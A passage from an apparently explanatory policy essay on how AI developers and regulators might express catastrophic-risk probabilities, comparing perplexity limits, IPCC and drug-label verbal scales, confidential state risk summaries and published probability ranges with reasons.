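Perplexity is easy to calculate, and it is lower when a model predicts text better. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words each time. Two companies that use the same text and divide it into words the same way can compare their results exactly, which they couldn't do with verbal ratings such as "low" and "very low".

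But companies could easily get round a limit on perplexity. It would give them a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Such training can make a model much better at hacking, for instance, without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while its model became more dangerous.

A precise number isn't necessarily a useful one. Perplexity, for example, is a proxy, and nobody has shown what probability of harm corresponds to a given perplexity. METR's sample limit of eight-hour hacking tasks is closer to the harm it is meant to prevent, but it would take more work to measure and would miss other dangers. Under the approach Koessler and colleagues recommend, companies would have to estimate how the proxy relates to the risk and change the limit when that relationship changed.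 More reinforcement learning would be a reason to change it.

### Middle courses

Developers could define their probability terms numerically without committing to a limit on risk. One proposal is for AI safety researchers to adopt the IPCC's terms, especially in public documents and for estimates of risk. The reasons given are that climate scientists have used and revised the terms for decades in a controversial field, and that writers who already use words such as "unlikely" might as well use them consistently. The experiments on fixed scales support the proposal's further suggestion of putting the numerical range in brackets after the word.

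The overlapping ranges of the IPCC scale have one advantage for safety. A regulator who reads "very unlikely", which means 0–10%, knows the highest probability that the author has in mind. On the American scale, an author who thinks the risk is at most 10% has to choose between two terms, because one of the ranges is 5–20%. But the IPCC scale doesn't distinguish between probabilities below 1%. The proposal acknowledges this and suggests that writers may need to give numbers for more extreme risks. That exception would cover most of the ratings in Anthropic's reports, so the IPCC terms would help more with forecasts about capabilities than with the risk of a catastrophe.

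A scale for AI catastrophes could instead divide the range below 1% into tenfold steps, as European drug labels do. "Low" might mean 0.1–1% a year, "very low" 0.01–0.1%, and "extremely low" anything less. Developers would still have to print the range next to the word, since patients still misread the drug terms after decades of official use. Even with a coarse scale like this, readers could have told whether Anthropic meant its change from "very low" to "low" in August 2026 to be a large one.

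Regulators could also collect numbers privately before they require developers to publish them. California's law already requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. The New York and Illinois laws, which take effect in January 2027, impose the same duty, and all three exempt the summaries from public records requests. Developers might be more candid in private, and regulators could learn how much estimates vary before deciding on a limit. But outside experts couldn't criticise the estimates, and much of the benefit of stating a number comes from that criticism.

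Requiring a published range with reasons avoids more of the objections than any other duty that involves probability. A range doesn't imply precision, and the good-faith exemption covers it. A developer also has less reason to adjust the figure if no automatic penalty or delay depends on it. The developer would have to include the details that translators otherwise have to guess. An invented example might read: "With our current safeguards, we estimate a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 200 that this model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths in the next 12 months. Our best estimate is 1 in 1,500. Most of the risk comes from possible undetected flaws in our monitoring."

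A stated probability range could still be badly wrong, and a developer might choose one so wide that it is almost uninformative. A rule could discourage this by requiring the developer to explain what evidence would narrow the range and to report in the next assessment whether it had obtained that evidence. If staff can't agree on a range, the developer could publish their individual estimates without names. A reader who saw fourteen estimates near 1 in 5,000 and two near 1 in 20 would know to ask what worried those two.
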